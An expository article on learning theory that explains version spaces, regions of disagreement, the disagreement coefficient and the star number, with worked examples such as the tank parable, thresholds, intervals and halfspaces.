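# Version Spaces, Regions of Disagreement and the Detection of Ambiguous Concepts

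## What are version spaces and regions of disagreement?

In machine learning, a version space is the set of rules that a learner could still adopt after seeing its labelled training examples. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which at least two of those rules give different labels. Both notions come from the study of concept learning, in which a program infers a yes-or-no category from labelled examples. They are used mainly in active learning, where the program also chooses which inputs a person should label next, because labelling takes human effort. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else, where a crawler can collect millions of pages quickly but a person has to read each page to label it.

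A hypothesis h is a function that labels each input x either 1 or 0. The hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses the learner may choose from. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) uses points in the plane as inputs and lets H contain every rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Each rectangle labels the points inside it 1 and the rest 0. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, H is roughly the set of functions the network could learn through training.

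A hypothesis is consistent with a training example when it gives that example's label. The version space V contains every hypothesis in H that is consistent with all the training examples. In set notation, the region of disagreement is

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}.

The region of disagreement contains every input to which at least two surviving hypotheses give different labels. The surviving hypotheses all give the same label to any input outside the region, even if no one has labelled that input.

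### The tank parable

For example, in a popular story about neural networks, the US Army trained a program that told American tanks from Russian ones with 100% accuracy. Analysts then noticed that the photographs of American tanks were taken on a sunny day and those of Russian tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told this version to *The New York Times* in 2017.

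The tank story almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collates versions going back to 1992 and reports that years of searching turned up no primary source for any of them. The versions also differ on what the network had picked up. Marvin Minsky said it was a difference in how the laboratory had developed two rolls of film, while an introductory book by Blay Whitby says it was the angle of the shadows, because the tanks were on the range in the morning and gone after lunch. The essay's best guess is that the story began when Edward Fredkin, at a conference in the 1960s, asked a speculative question about a real project whose photographs did not have the flaw. The story is still useful as a parable, since its logic fits into a very small table.

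Suppose each photograph has two binary features. Feature 1 is the tank type (1 for American, 0 for Russian) and feature 2 is the brightness (1 for bright, 0 for dark). A Boolean function assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each of the four possible patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Let H contain all 16. In the training photographs, every American tank is in a bright picture labelled 1, and every Russian tank is in a dark picture labelled 0. These labels fix a function's value on two patterns and leave it free on the other two, so four functions in H fit the training data.

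| Surviving hypothesis | Bright American | Dark Russian | Dark American | Bright Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (tank type) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 (brightness) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (both features) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (either feature) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The region of disagreement consists of the two mismatched patterns. Adding more photographs of the matched kinds does not change it, however many are added. An ordinary test would not help either. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 retelling, the researchers held back half of their 200 photographs, and the network classified all of those correctly. Any of the four functions would have passed the corresponding test here, because the held-back photographs contain the same coincidence as the rest.

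A label on a mismatched photograph rules out two of the four functions. If someone labels a dark American tank 1, tank type and OR remain; if they label it 0, brightness and AND remain. A label on a bright Russian tank then separates the remaining two. Identifying the concept therefore requires one label on each of the two mismatched patterns.

The version space and the region of disagreement depend on H as well as on the photographs. If H contained only the two single-feature rules, the same two patterns would be contested, but a label on either one would leave only one rule. If H contained only functions of tank type, just one hypothesis would fit the photographs, and no pattern would be contested.

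### Candidate elimination and the region of uncertainty

The term "version space" comes from Tom Mitchell's work on programs that learn symbolic rules. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a method that finds, without backtracking, every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. It discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The method, called candidate elimination, keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and removes those that conflict with each new one, whereas most learning procedures, then and since, settle on one rule.

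Listing every consistent hypothesis is rarely possible, so the procedure in Mitchell's fuller 1982 account, which Cohn and colleagues summarise, stores only the most specific ones, in a set S, and the most general ones, in a set G. One concept is more general than another if it contains everything the other contains and more. Every consistent hypothesis lies between some member of S and some member of G. When a positive example arrives, the procedure expands any member of S that excludes it, just enough to include it, and discards any member of G that excludes it. When a negative example arrives, the procedure shrinks any member of G that includes it, just enough to exclude it, and discards any member of S that includes it.

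For the tank photographs, before any labels, S contains the function that always gives 0 and G the function that always gives 1. The first bright American tank generalizes S to AND, the most specific function that gives that pattern a 1. The first dark Russian tank narrows G to OR, the most general function that gives that pattern a 0. AND and OR differ on the two mismatched patterns, so in this case comparing S and G gives the whole region of disagreement.

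For rectangles, S contains only the smallest box around the positive examples, and every point inside that box must be positive. To test a point x outside it, we can stretch the box until it just reaches x. If the stretched box includes a negative example, no consistent rectangle can include x, so x must be negative. Otherwise both boxes are consistent but disagree about x, so x is contested. Even for rectangles, the region of disagreement has an awkward shape, because negative examples near the corners of the box cut what Cohn and colleagues call "nicks" in the region's outer edge. David Haussler pointed out in 1987 that in richer classes S and G can grow exponentially with the number of training examples.

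Researchers next turned from the surviving hypotheses to the inputs on which they differ. In *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989) described a "region of uncertainty", the part of the input domain where the learner believes that misclassification is still possible, and proposed requesting labels only there. Their 1994 paper formally defined the region, as above, as the points on which two consistent concepts disagree, and described a neural network that approximates the method. Later writers mostly call it the "region of disagreement". This name is better because a single classifier can be uncertain about an input for reasons other than a disagreement between consistent classifiers, such as an output near 0.5.

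### Distance, diameter and region mass

The region of disagreement is a set of inputs, and we measure its size by how often those inputs occur. Let P be the training distribution, from which the training inputs come, and Q the deployment distribution, from which later inputs come. Three quantities recur throughout the theory, and each has a version under P and a version under Q.

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a random input differently. As *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) writes it, for inputs x from a distribution D,

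d_D(h₁, h₂) = Pr[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)].

When the inputs form a fixed finite dataset, the distance between two hypotheses is the fraction of points on which they differ. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines it this way. The diameter of the version space is the largest distance between any two of its members (strictly, the supremum). The region mass is the probability that a random input falls in the region of disagreement, written P(DIS(V)) for the training distribution and Q(DIS(V)) for deployment.

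The lecture notes *Active Learning* call this distance a pseudo-metric because two different hypotheses can be at distance zero if they differ only on inputs that never occur. In the tank example, mismatched photographs have probability zero under P, so all four surviving functions are at distance zero from one another, and the diameter and region mass are both zero. Now let Q produce all four patterns equally often. The hypotheses and the region stay the same, but the region mass becomes 1/2. Tank type and brightness differ on both mismatched patterns, so their distance is 1/2. Tank type and AND differ only on dark American tanks, so their distance is 1/4. The diameter is 1/2.

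Cohn and colleagues assume that the correct concept belongs to H and that the labels contain no errors. They note that the region mass is then an upper limit on the error of whichever hypothesis the learner picks from the version space. The correct concept is always in the version space, so any other hypothesis there disagrees with it wherever that hypothesis errs, and all such errors lie inside the region. The region mass is also the probability that the label of the next random example will eliminate at least one hypothesis, which happens exactly when the example lies in the region.

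The region mass can be a very pessimistic limit on error, though. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* considers a version space that holds the correct concept and n rivals. In the simplest case, each rival is wrong only on its own slice of the inputs, and each slice has probability 1/n. The slices don't overlap and together cover all the inputs, so the region mass is n × 1/n = 1. With n = 100, each rival is right 99% of the time, yet every input has a rival that gets it wrong. A version space can therefore have a small diameter but a large region mass, and the disagreement coefficient measures how large the region mass can be relative to the diameter.

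### Realizability and the number of labels

A learning problem is realizable when some hypothesis in H labels every input correctly. Much of the theory of version spaces depends on this condition, because it ensures that the correct hypothesis never leaves V. If all the hypotheses in V give an input the same label, that label must therefore be correct. Jamieson (2010), in *Realizable Active Learning Notes*, concludes that the learner doesn't need to ask for labels outside the region of disagreement. CAL, an algorithm named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, is based on this principle.

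Without realizability, the inference fails. If the true distinction between the tanks depended on some third feature, the four surviving functions could agree on a photograph and all be wrong about it. The version space can also be empty, since no function can fit two identical inputs with opposite labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternatives to realizability. In the agnostic setting, inputs and labels may be related in any way, and the learner tries only to come close to the best hypothesis in H. The paper studies one of the models between these two settings, in which every input has a definite correct label but the rule that assigns it may lie outside H. This might happen with a detailed medical scan, where the image determines the diagnosis but the chosen class of classifiers is too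 simple to express how.

How fast the surviving hypotheses become accurate depends on the flexibility of H, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the class can shatter. The 16 Boolean functions shatter all four patterns, so d = 4 for that class. The rectangles also have d = 4. They can produce every labelling of four points arranged in a diamond, but they cannot shatter any five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the rest.

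In the realizable case, the standard result is that a number of random labelled examples of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for every hypothesis in the version space to have error at most ε under P, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, credits it to Vapnik in 1982 and to Anselm Blumer and colleagues in 1989. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which is what ε and δ express.) Jamieson's notes give a version with explicit constants: after n examples, with probability above 1 − δ, no hypothesis in V has error greater than

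(4d log(2en/d) + log(2/δ)) / n.

With d = 4, natural logarithms and 99% confidence, the limit is about 1.6% for 10,000 labels and about 0.2% for 100,000. The constants are loose. A lower bound that Hanneke quotes from Blumer and colleagues implies that, for the least favourable distribution, no method can guarantee 1.6% error at that confidence with fewer than about 280 labels. Hanneke removed the factor log(1/ε) by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping subsets of the data. The older upper bound is more useful for asking how much the survivors can differ, because it applies to every survivor at once, while Hanneke's applies to the vote.

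If every survivor is within ε of the correct hypothesis, then any two survivors are within 2ε of each other, so the diameter of V under P is at most 2ε. In the calculation above, after 10,000 labels no two survivors differ on more than about 3.2% of training-type inputs. This is a strong result, but it applies only to inputs drawn from P. In the tank example, one photograph of each kind brings the error under P to zero for all four functions, yet the functions still disagree on half of the patterns.

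### Novel inputs and contested inputs

Being contested and being novel are different properties of an input. An input is novel when it is unlike the training inputs, which depends only on the training distribution. Whether it is contested depends on the labels and on H.

Linear classifiers show that a point's distance from the training data does not determine whether its label is contested. Let H contain every straight line in the plane, with one side labelled "+" and the other "−". Hanneke's 2014 survey describes a new, unlabelled point that lies on the "−" side of every line separating the examples seen so far, so the learner can deduce its label without asking. Such a point can be arbitrarily far from the data. For example, it can lie on the ray that starts at a "+" example and passes through a "−" example, at any distance beyond the "−" example. Any line that placed the point on the "+"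 side would also place that "−" example there, so the point's label is uncontested. A point in the gap between the "+" and "−" examples is contested if the separating line can still shift to either side of it, even though it may have training examples close by in both directions.

Having few labels has the same effect in the tank example. Suppose someone has labelled only the bright American photographs. Eight functions still fit the labels, and they disagree about dark Russian tanks, even though these may appear in half of the unlabelled training photographs.

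Conversely, a novel input can be uncontested. If all the training photographs came from forests, a bright picture of an American tank in a desert would be novel. But the functions in H depend only on tank type and brightness, so all four survivors would label it 1. Their agreement is only as reliable as the decision to leave the background out of H. If H also contained functions of the background, some of them would fit every training label and still label the desert photograph 0, so it would be contested.

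Enlarging H thus tends to make novel inputs contested. If H contains every possible function, every input without a label is contested, because nothing in the data rules out either answer. The two-feature class already contains every possible function on its four patterns, so the contested patterns there are exactly the ones that no training photograph shows.

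## How is the disagreement coefficient defined and calculated?

The disagreement coefficient, written θ, relates the mass of the region of disagreement to the diameter of the version space. It is the largest amount of disagreement mass per unit of distance from the target h*, the hypothesis in H that gives the correct labels.

The definition begins with a ball of hypotheses. For a radius r, the ball B(h*, r) contains every hypothesis in H within distance r of the target under the training distribution P:

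B(h*, r) = {h in H : d_P(h, h*) ≤ r}.

The ball has its own region of disagreement, DIS(B(h*, r)). If two hypotheses give an input different labels, one of them must differ from h* there. To find the region, it is therefore enough to look for inputs on which some hypothesis in the ball departs from the target, a shortcut that *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* uses in its proofs. The coefficient is the mass of the region divided by the radius, at whichever radius makes this ratio largest:

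θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r.

The floor ε is the smallest distance from the target that matters for the problem, usually the error the learner is aiming for. Many papers set ε to zero and just write θ.

A single hypothesis at distance r from the target disagrees with it on a fraction r of the inputs, so the ratio is 1. If ten hypotheses at distance r all err on the same inputs, the region of disagreement still covers only a fraction r. If they err on ten non-overlapping sets of inputs, the region covers 10r, and the ratio is 10. θ is roughly the number of non-overlapping ways in which a hypothesis can be wrong by the same small amount.

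If every surviving hypothesis is within r of the target, the version space lies inside the ball, so for any r above the floor

P(DIS(V)) ≤ θ(ε) × r.

Suppose every surviving classifier disagrees with the target on at most 0.1% of inputs. With θ = 2, at most 0.2% of inputs are contested. With θ = 1,000, the limit is 100%, so every input may be contested. The accuracy of the chosen classifier alone does not distinguish these two problems.

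The ratio cannot exceed 1/ε, because the mass is at most 1 and the radius is greater than ε. When θ(ε) is close to 1/ε, the inequality above gives almost no information about surviving hypotheses at radii near ε. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) also sets a minimum of 1 for the coefficient, which matters when no hypothesis in H is close enough to the target to create any disagreement. If ε falls by a factor of c, θ(ε) rises by at most a factor of c. A smaller ball lies inside a larger one, so its contested mass is no greater, and only the smaller radius can raise the ratio.

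Published values of θ may not be comparable, because θ depends on the target as well as on H and P, and papers treat the target differently. The decision-tree paper defines the coefficient of a class as the largest value over all targets in the class. Other authors give a separate value for each target, and for some classes these values range from 4 to infinity.

### The problem that Hanneke introduced it to solve

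Steve Hanneke introduced the coefficient in 2007 to analyse A² ("agnostic active"), an algorithm that Maria-Florina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford had published the year before. A² adapts CAL to noisy labels. CAL discards a hypothesis after a single conflict with a label, which is unsafe if the label may be wrong, so A² discards one only when the labels show with high confidence that it is worse than the best hypothesis in H. Its designers had proved that it saves labels in a few special cases, including thresholds on a line and halfspaces under a uniform distribution, but nobody had worked out in general how many labels it needs.

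*A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) gives what its abstract describes as the first nontrivial general-purpose upper bound on label complexity in the agnostic setting. The bound holds for any class of finite VC dimension and any pattern of noise, and it reflects the structure of the problem through θ. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) credits Hanneke with the coefficient and extends it from zero-one loss to other loss functions.

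Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that Kenneth Alexander had studied a "capacity function" related to the disagreement coefficient, θ, in statistics in the 1980s, for learning from randomly chosen labels. Within active learning, Sanjoy Dasgupta's "splitting index" of 2005 also came before θ and sometimes gives smaller label bounds. Hanneke says later work favoured θ because the algorithms are simple, the analysis extends to noisy labels, and the coefficient is often easy to calculate.

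### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1. A threshold hypothesis h_z labels x as 1 if x ≥ z and as 0 otherwise. Two thresholds z and z′ disagree only on the inputs between them, so their distance is |z − z′|.

The ball of radius r around h_z therefore contains the thresholds from z − r to z + r. These thresholds disagree on the inputs in the same range, which have mass 2r if the range fits between 0 and 1. Dividing by r gives 2. If the range extends below 0 or above 1, the mass and the ratio are both smaller. Hence θ = 2 for every target strictly between 0 and 1.

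For example, if the target is 0.3 and the radius is 0.1, the contested inputs run from 0.2 to 0.4. The factor of 2 arises because a threshold can be too far left or too far right. Thresholds on the same side of the target misclassify overlapping sets of inputs.

The lecture notes *Active Learning* show that θ ≤ 2 for thresholds under any distribution, not just the uniform one. A ball of radius r contains only thresholds separated from its center by probability at most r on either side, so the region of disagreement has probability at most 2r.

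### Intervals and rare concepts

Now let each hypothesis label the inputs from a to b as 1 and the rest as 0, with the inputs again uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the target interval has width w = b − a and lies away from the ends of the line. The calculation depends on whether the radius is smaller than w.

When r < w, every interval in the ball overlaps the target, because an interval that missed it would mislabel all the target's positive inputs and so be at a distance of at least w. For overlapping intervals, the distance is the shift in the left endpoint plus the shift in the right endpoint. Either endpoint can move by up to r in either direction if the other stays still. The contested inputs therefore form two bands of width 2r, one around a and one around b, with a total mass of at most 4r. The mass is exactly 4r when r is small enough that the bands do not overlap, so the ratio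 reaches 4.

When r ≥ w, the ball also contains intervals that miss the target completely. Take an interval of zero width at any point c. It labels the whole target 0, which is an error of w, and it labels c as 1, which adds nothing because a single point has zero probability. Since c can be anywhere, every input is contested. The mass is 1 and the ratio is 1/r, which is largest at r = w. Putting the two cases together, Hanneke obtains

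θ = max(1/w, 4).

A concept that covers half of the inputs has θ = 4, one that covers a tenth has θ = 10, and one that covers a thousandth has θ = 1,000. A rare concept has a large coefficient because a hypothesis can miss it entirely and still be very accurate, and the hypothesis's few positive labels can be anywhere. If the target has zero width, so the correct label is practically always 0, then θ(ε) = 1/ε, the largest value possible. No matter how many negative examples the learner has seen, a narrow enough interval still fits between them.

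The large value describes an early stage of learning. *Activized Learning* explains that CAL has to request the label of every input until it sees a positive example. With w = 0.001, that takes 1,000 random draws on average. The positive example eliminates every interval that does not contain it, so the remaining intervals disagree only on inputs in the gaps between the known positives and the nearest known negatives on either side. The learner then effectively has two threshold problems, one at each end of the interval.

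### Halfspaces through the origin

In this case the inputs are drawn uniformly from the surface of the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each hypothesis cuts the sphere in half with a flat boundary through the centre and labels one side 1 and the other 0. The VC dimension of this class is also d.

Two boundaries at an angle α to each other create two opposite wedges of disagreement, which together cover a fraction α/π of the sphere. The ball of radius r therefore contains every hypothesis whose boundary is at an angle of at most πr to the target's. If the target's boundary is the equator, tilting it by up to πr can bring it to any point within an angle πr of the equator, but no further. The region of disagreement is therefore a band around the equator, with its edges at a height of sin(πr) above and below.

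In three dimensions, the mass of the band follows from Archimedes' theorem that the fraction of a sphere's surface between two parallel planes equals the distance between the planes divided by the sphere's diameter. Here the planes are 2 sin(πr) apart and the diameter is 2, so the mass is sin(πr). The ratio sin(πr)/r rises toward π as r shrinks, so θ = π.

With more dimensions, more of the surface lies close to the equator. The squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so each of them averages 1/d, and the typical height of a random point above or below the equator is about 1/√d. A thin band of fixed height thus takes up a fraction of the surface that grows like √d. For large d and small r the mass is approximately √(2πd) × r, or about 2.5√d × r. Hanneke gives limits that hold for every d above 2:

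(π/4)√d ≤ θ ≤ π√d.

With d = 100, these limits are about 8 and 31, and the approximation gives 25. If all the surviving classifiers are within 0.1% of the target, they can disagree on about 2.5% of the inputs. With d = 10,000, the figure is about 25%. It grows much more slowly than the dimension, but enough to matter for classifiers with thousands of features.

Real inputs are rarely uniform on a sphere. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) proves an upper bound of order √d × log(1/ε) on the disagreement coefficient for isotropic log-concave distributions, a broader family that includes the standard Gaussian. For distributions that are only nearly log-concave, the power of d is slightly above 1/2. The argument is similar to the one for the sphere. A hypothesis close to the target can disagree with it only on inputs that are near the target's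 boundary or exceptionally far from the centre, and the distant inputs are too rare to add much mass to the region of disagreement.

### Single-point concepts

The last calculation is the simplest and gives the worst result. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs. H contains the hypothesis that labels every input 0 and, for each input, a hypothesis that labels only that input 1. The target is the hypothesis that labels every input 0. For example, the inputs might be N documents known to include at most one forgery, when in fact none is forged.

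Every other hypothesis differs from the target on one input, so its distance from the target is 1/N. When r is below 1/N, the ball contains only the target, so the region of disagreement is empty. When r reaches 1/N, the ball contains every hypothesis. Each one differs from the target on a different input, so the mass of the region of disagreement jumps from 0 to 1, and the ratio is 1 ÷ (1/N) = N. At larger radii the mass stays at 1 and the ratio falls. Hence θ = N, provided that the floor on r is below 1/N.

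In the earlier example, where each rival is wrong on a separate slice of the inputs, setting N = 1,000 puts all the hypotheses in H within 0.1% of the target. Before any labels arrive, all the inputs are contested. Suppose 600 different inputs then receive the label 0. That leaves 400 rivals and 400 contested inputs, so the region mass is 40%. This is below the 100% limit from θ × r because the version space no longer fills the ball. But each label removes only one rival, so the region disappears only when all 1,000 inputs have labels.

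The VC dimension does not determine the size of the disagreement coefficient θ. It is 1 for the single-point class, since no hypothesis labels two inputs 1, and it is also 1 for thresholds, whose coefficient is 2. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that, for any class, the largest value of θ over all targets and distributions is the star number.

Ordinary classes can contain single-point concepts. The decision-tree paper considers n data points along a diagonal, so that all the features of the ith point equal i. A tree can isolate any one of these points by testing that one feature is not too large and another is not too small. If the correct label is always 0, each tree that labels only one point 1 is at distance 1/n from the target. Together, these trees put every point in the region of disagreement, so θ is at least n.

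### The target, the distribution and the class

The single-point class also shows how much the coefficient depends on the target. Suppose that one document is a forgery. The all-negative hypothesis is then at distance 1/N from the target, because it misses the forgery. Every other incorrect hypothesis is at distance 2/N, because it also flags a genuine document. The whole collection therefore enters the region of disagreement only at r = 2/N, and the coefficient falls from N to N/2.

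In the formula for intervals, the width w is the probability that an input falls inside the target. An interval that covers half of the line but contains only 0.1% of the inputs has θ = 1,000, while the same interval has θ = 4 when the inputs are spread evenly.

Enlarging H can have an even greater effect. Suppose the target is an interval that covers half of the inputs, and H is expanded from single intervals to all unions of two intervals, with the target and inputs unchanged. The target needs only one interval, so a classifier can use the second to add a tiny interval around any point outside the target, or to leave a tiny gap around any point inside it. Such classifiers are very close to the target, so the region of disagreement includes every input at every radius. Hanneke gets θ(ε) = 1/ε, compared with 4 for single intervals.

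For the tank photographs, let H contain all 16 functions of the two features, and let tank type be the target. In training, the two matched patterns each have probability 1/2. At any radius below 1/2, the ball contains only the four functions that fit the training photographs, and these don't disagree on any pattern that occurs in training. At r = 1/2, the ball also contains functions that are wrong on one or the other matched pattern, so the region of disagreement has probability 1, and dividing by r gives θ = 2. If all four patterns are equally likely, as they are at deployment, the region of disagreement has probability 1 at r = 1/4, and θ = 4.

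The low value of 2 under the training distribution P does not reflect the mismatched photographs, since these have probability zero under P. For smaller changes in the distribution, Hanneke shows that θ changes by at most a factor of k² if no set of inputs becomes more than k times as likely or less than 1/k times as likely. Doubling the probability of some inputs and halving that of others could thus change θ by at most a factor of 4. The bound does not apply to a change from matched photographs to mismatched ones, because no finite k is large enough.

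### One coefficient, many radii

Because θ is a supremum, it reflects only the largest ratio at radii above the floor. Problems with similar coefficients can therefore behave very differently. The table compares three problems with a coefficient of about 100: a target interval that covers 1% of the inputs, the single-point class with N = 100 and an all-negative target, and the class of halfspaces in 1,600 dimensions. For each radius, it gives the probability mass of the inputs on which hypotheses in the ball disagree. The halfspace values are approximate.

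| Radius r | Interval with w = 0.01 | Single points, N = 100 | Halfspaces, d = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 0% | 47% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.1%, the inequality with θ = 100 caps the contested share of inputs at 10% in all three problems. This is about right for the halfspaces but 25 times too high for the interval. For the single points, the true share is zero because the ball contains only the target. The interval and the single points have a coefficient of 100 because hypotheses that err in entirely different places all enter the ball at once when the radius reaches 1%.

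Raising the floor to 1% would not remove the jump, since θ(ε) covers every radius above ε. It would be more informative to keep the ratio as a function of the radius,

τ(r) = P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r,

of which θ is the largest value. Hanneke mentions this function as a version of the capacity function that Evarist Giné and Vladimir Koltchinskii later studied. For the interval, τ(0.001) = 4 and τ(0.01) = 100.

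Which of the two is more useful depends on the question. An active learner starts with surviving classifiers far from the target and gradually rules out the more distant ones, so the number of labels it needs depends on the ratio at every radius along the way, and a single large value can account for most of those labels. Someone who already has a trained classifier, and knows that all the survivors are within 0.1% of the target, needs only τ at that radius to bound the share of inputs from the training distribution on which the survivors still disagree.

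## How do the size and geometry of the hypothesis class determine the coefficient?

The number of hypotheses in H gives an upper bound on θ but does not determine it. Each other hypothesis within distance r of the target disagrees with it on a set of inputs with mass at most r. The region of disagreement is the union of these sets, so its mass is at most r(|H| − 1), which gives θ ≤ |H| − 1. How far θ falls below this bound depends on how much the sets overlap.

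Two classes on the same N equally likely points, arranged in a row, show how widely the coefficient can vary. The first contains the thresholds, each of which assigns 1 to every point from some position onward and 0 to the rest, plus the hypothesis that assigns 0 to every point. The second contains the single-point concepts, each of which assigns 1 to exactly one point, plus the same all-zero hypothesis. Both classes have N + 1 hypotheses and VC dimension 1.

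With N = 1,000, θ can be at most 1,000 for either class. But it is 2 for the thresholds, whose error sets are nested on each side of the target, and 1,000 for the single-point concepts with an all-negative target, whose error sets don't overlap.

Each class can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each hypothesis and a line between any two hypotheses that differ on exactly one point. Both graphs have N + 1 dots and N lines, but they have different shapes. The thresholds form a chain, in which no dot has more than two neighbours. The single-point concepts form a star, with the all-negative hypothesis at the centre and a line from it to each of the other N.

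### The star number

Hanneke and Yang define the star number of a hypothesis class H as the size of its largest star set. A list of points is a star set if there is a centre h₀ in H such that, for every point on the list, H contains a hypothesis that differs from h₀ on that point and agrees with h₀ on all the other points on the list. These hypotheses may differ from h₀ anywhere off the list. The star number is infinite if star sets can be arbitrarily large.

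Thresholds on a line have star number 2. The point just below the threshold and the point just above it form a star set, because the threshold can move past either one alone. No three points form a star set, because at least two of them lie on the same side of the threshold, and moving it past the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one.

For intervals it is infinite, because given any number of points and a centre that labels them all 0, a narrow enough interval can contain any one of the points without the others. It is also infinite for straight lines in the plane, because however many points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest.

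A minimum width makes the star number of intervals finite. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every interval must have width at least w. If the points are slightly more than w/2 apart, an interval of width w centred on one of them misses its neighbours. About 2/w points fit, and Hanneke and Yang show that no star set can exceed this by more than two points.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Star number |
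|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 |
| Single points and all-negative, N inputs | 1 | N |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite |
| Intervals of width at least 0.1, inputs from 0 to 1 | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| Straight lines in the plane | 3 | infinite |
| All functions on N inputs | N | N |

The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension. If H shatters a set of points, it can produce every labelling of them, including the all-negative labelling and each labelling with exactly one positive, so the set is also a star set. The VC dimension places no upper limit on the star number, as intervals show.

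### The worst case over targets and distributions

Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest value of θ(ε), over all targets in H and all distributions of inputs, is

min(star number, 1/ε).

θ can be this large when each of the m points in a star set has probability 1/m. All other inputs then have probability zero, so each hypothesis that flips one point is at distance exactly 1/m from the centre. The ratio at r = 1/m is therefore m, as with the single-point concepts. The term 1/ε is the general upper bound from the previous section, which applies when m is so large that 1/m falls below ε, the floor on r.

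θ also cannot exceed the star number, at least when there are finitely many inputs. From the hypotheses within distance r of the target, we can select as few as possible whose error sets still cover the region of disagreement. Each selected hypothesis must err on some input where no other selected hypothesis errs, since otherwise we could drop it. Choosing one such input for each hypothesis gives a star set centred on the target, so the number of selected hypotheses is at most the star number. Each error set has mass at most r, so the region has mass at most the star number times r.

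For the tank photographs, the class of all 16 functions has star number 4, which is the largest value θ can take under any distribution. The coefficient reaches this value when all four patterns are equally likely. For intervals of width at least 0.1, θ is at most 22 under the deployment distribution Q as well as under P.

Hanneke and Yang also show that the star number is the worst case of several other measures that researchers had developed separately. One of these is the fewest labels that a teacher who knows the target must reveal to settle the labels of m given points. In the worst case, the teacher needs min(star number, m) labels. For a threshold, two labels are enough, one on each side of it. For an all-negative target in the single-point class, the teacher has to reveal all m labels.

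When the star number is infinite, the theorem gives only the upper bound 1/ε, which holds for any class. This is the usual case, since intervals, rectangles and linear classifiers with two or more features all have infinite star numbers. A useful bound for these classes requires assumptions about the inputs or the target.

### What happens when H grows

Suppose H′ contains every hypothesis in H and some others. Every hypothesis in H that fits the training labels is also in H′, so the version space and its region of disagreement either grow or stay the same. The same is true of the ball around a given target and its region of disagreement. For the same target and distribution, θ is therefore at least as large for H′ as for H.

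When we add hypotheses to a class, how much the disagreement coefficient θ rises depends on where the new hypotheses err. Adding more thresholds between the existing ones leaves θ at 2. But if we add, for each of the N points, a hypothesis that differs from the target only at that point, θ rises from 2 to N.

The extreme case is the class of all functions, where the functions consistent with the labels disagree on every unlabeled input. On N equally likely points, this class contains 2ᴺ functions, and θ = N for every target. The single-point class has only N + 1 hypotheses but also reaches θ = N for an all-negative target, so the remaining functions add nothing to θ for that target. They matter once a positive label arrives. Suppose 600 of 1,000 points have the label 0. In both classes, the hypotheses consistent with these labels disagree on the other 400 points. If the next label is 1, only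 one hypothesis in the single-point class fits the labels, so no disagreement remains, while the class of all functions still has disagreement on 399 points.

Shrinking H can reduce the coefficient θ, but it is safe only if the correct concept stays in the class. For intervals, requiring a minimum width of 0.1 keeps θ at or below 22. But if the true interval has width 0.05, the problem is no longer realizable.

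### Smooth classes with few parameters

Hanneke shows that θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks if and only if the target's disagreement boundary has probability zero. This boundary is the set of inputs that stay in the region of disagreement however small the ball around the target becomes. For a threshold with inputs spread evenly, the boundary is a single point, the threshold itself. For a single interval in the class of unions of two intervals, the boundary includes every input.

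In 2009 Friedman, in *Active Learning for Smooth Problems*, gave general conditions under which θ is finite. A hypothesis in his setting has m adjustable parameters, and it labels an input 1 when some function f of the input and the parameters is at most zero. The function f has continuous derivatives, and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on a bounded domain. Friedman adds three conditions:

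- f has a nonzero slope across the boundary between the two labels.
- Every small change in the parameters moves that boundary somewhere.
- No two settings of the parameters give the same classifier, even in the limit.

His argument divides the target's boundary into small patches. When the parameters change slightly, each patch shifts by an amount that is almost exactly linear in the change. The distance between the target and the new classifier is the total area the patches sweep out. With one parameter, a single number fixes the shift of every patch. Two classifiers at distance r from the target, one in each direction, therefore bound the whole region of disagreement, which has mass 2r, so the ratio is 2, as for thresholds.

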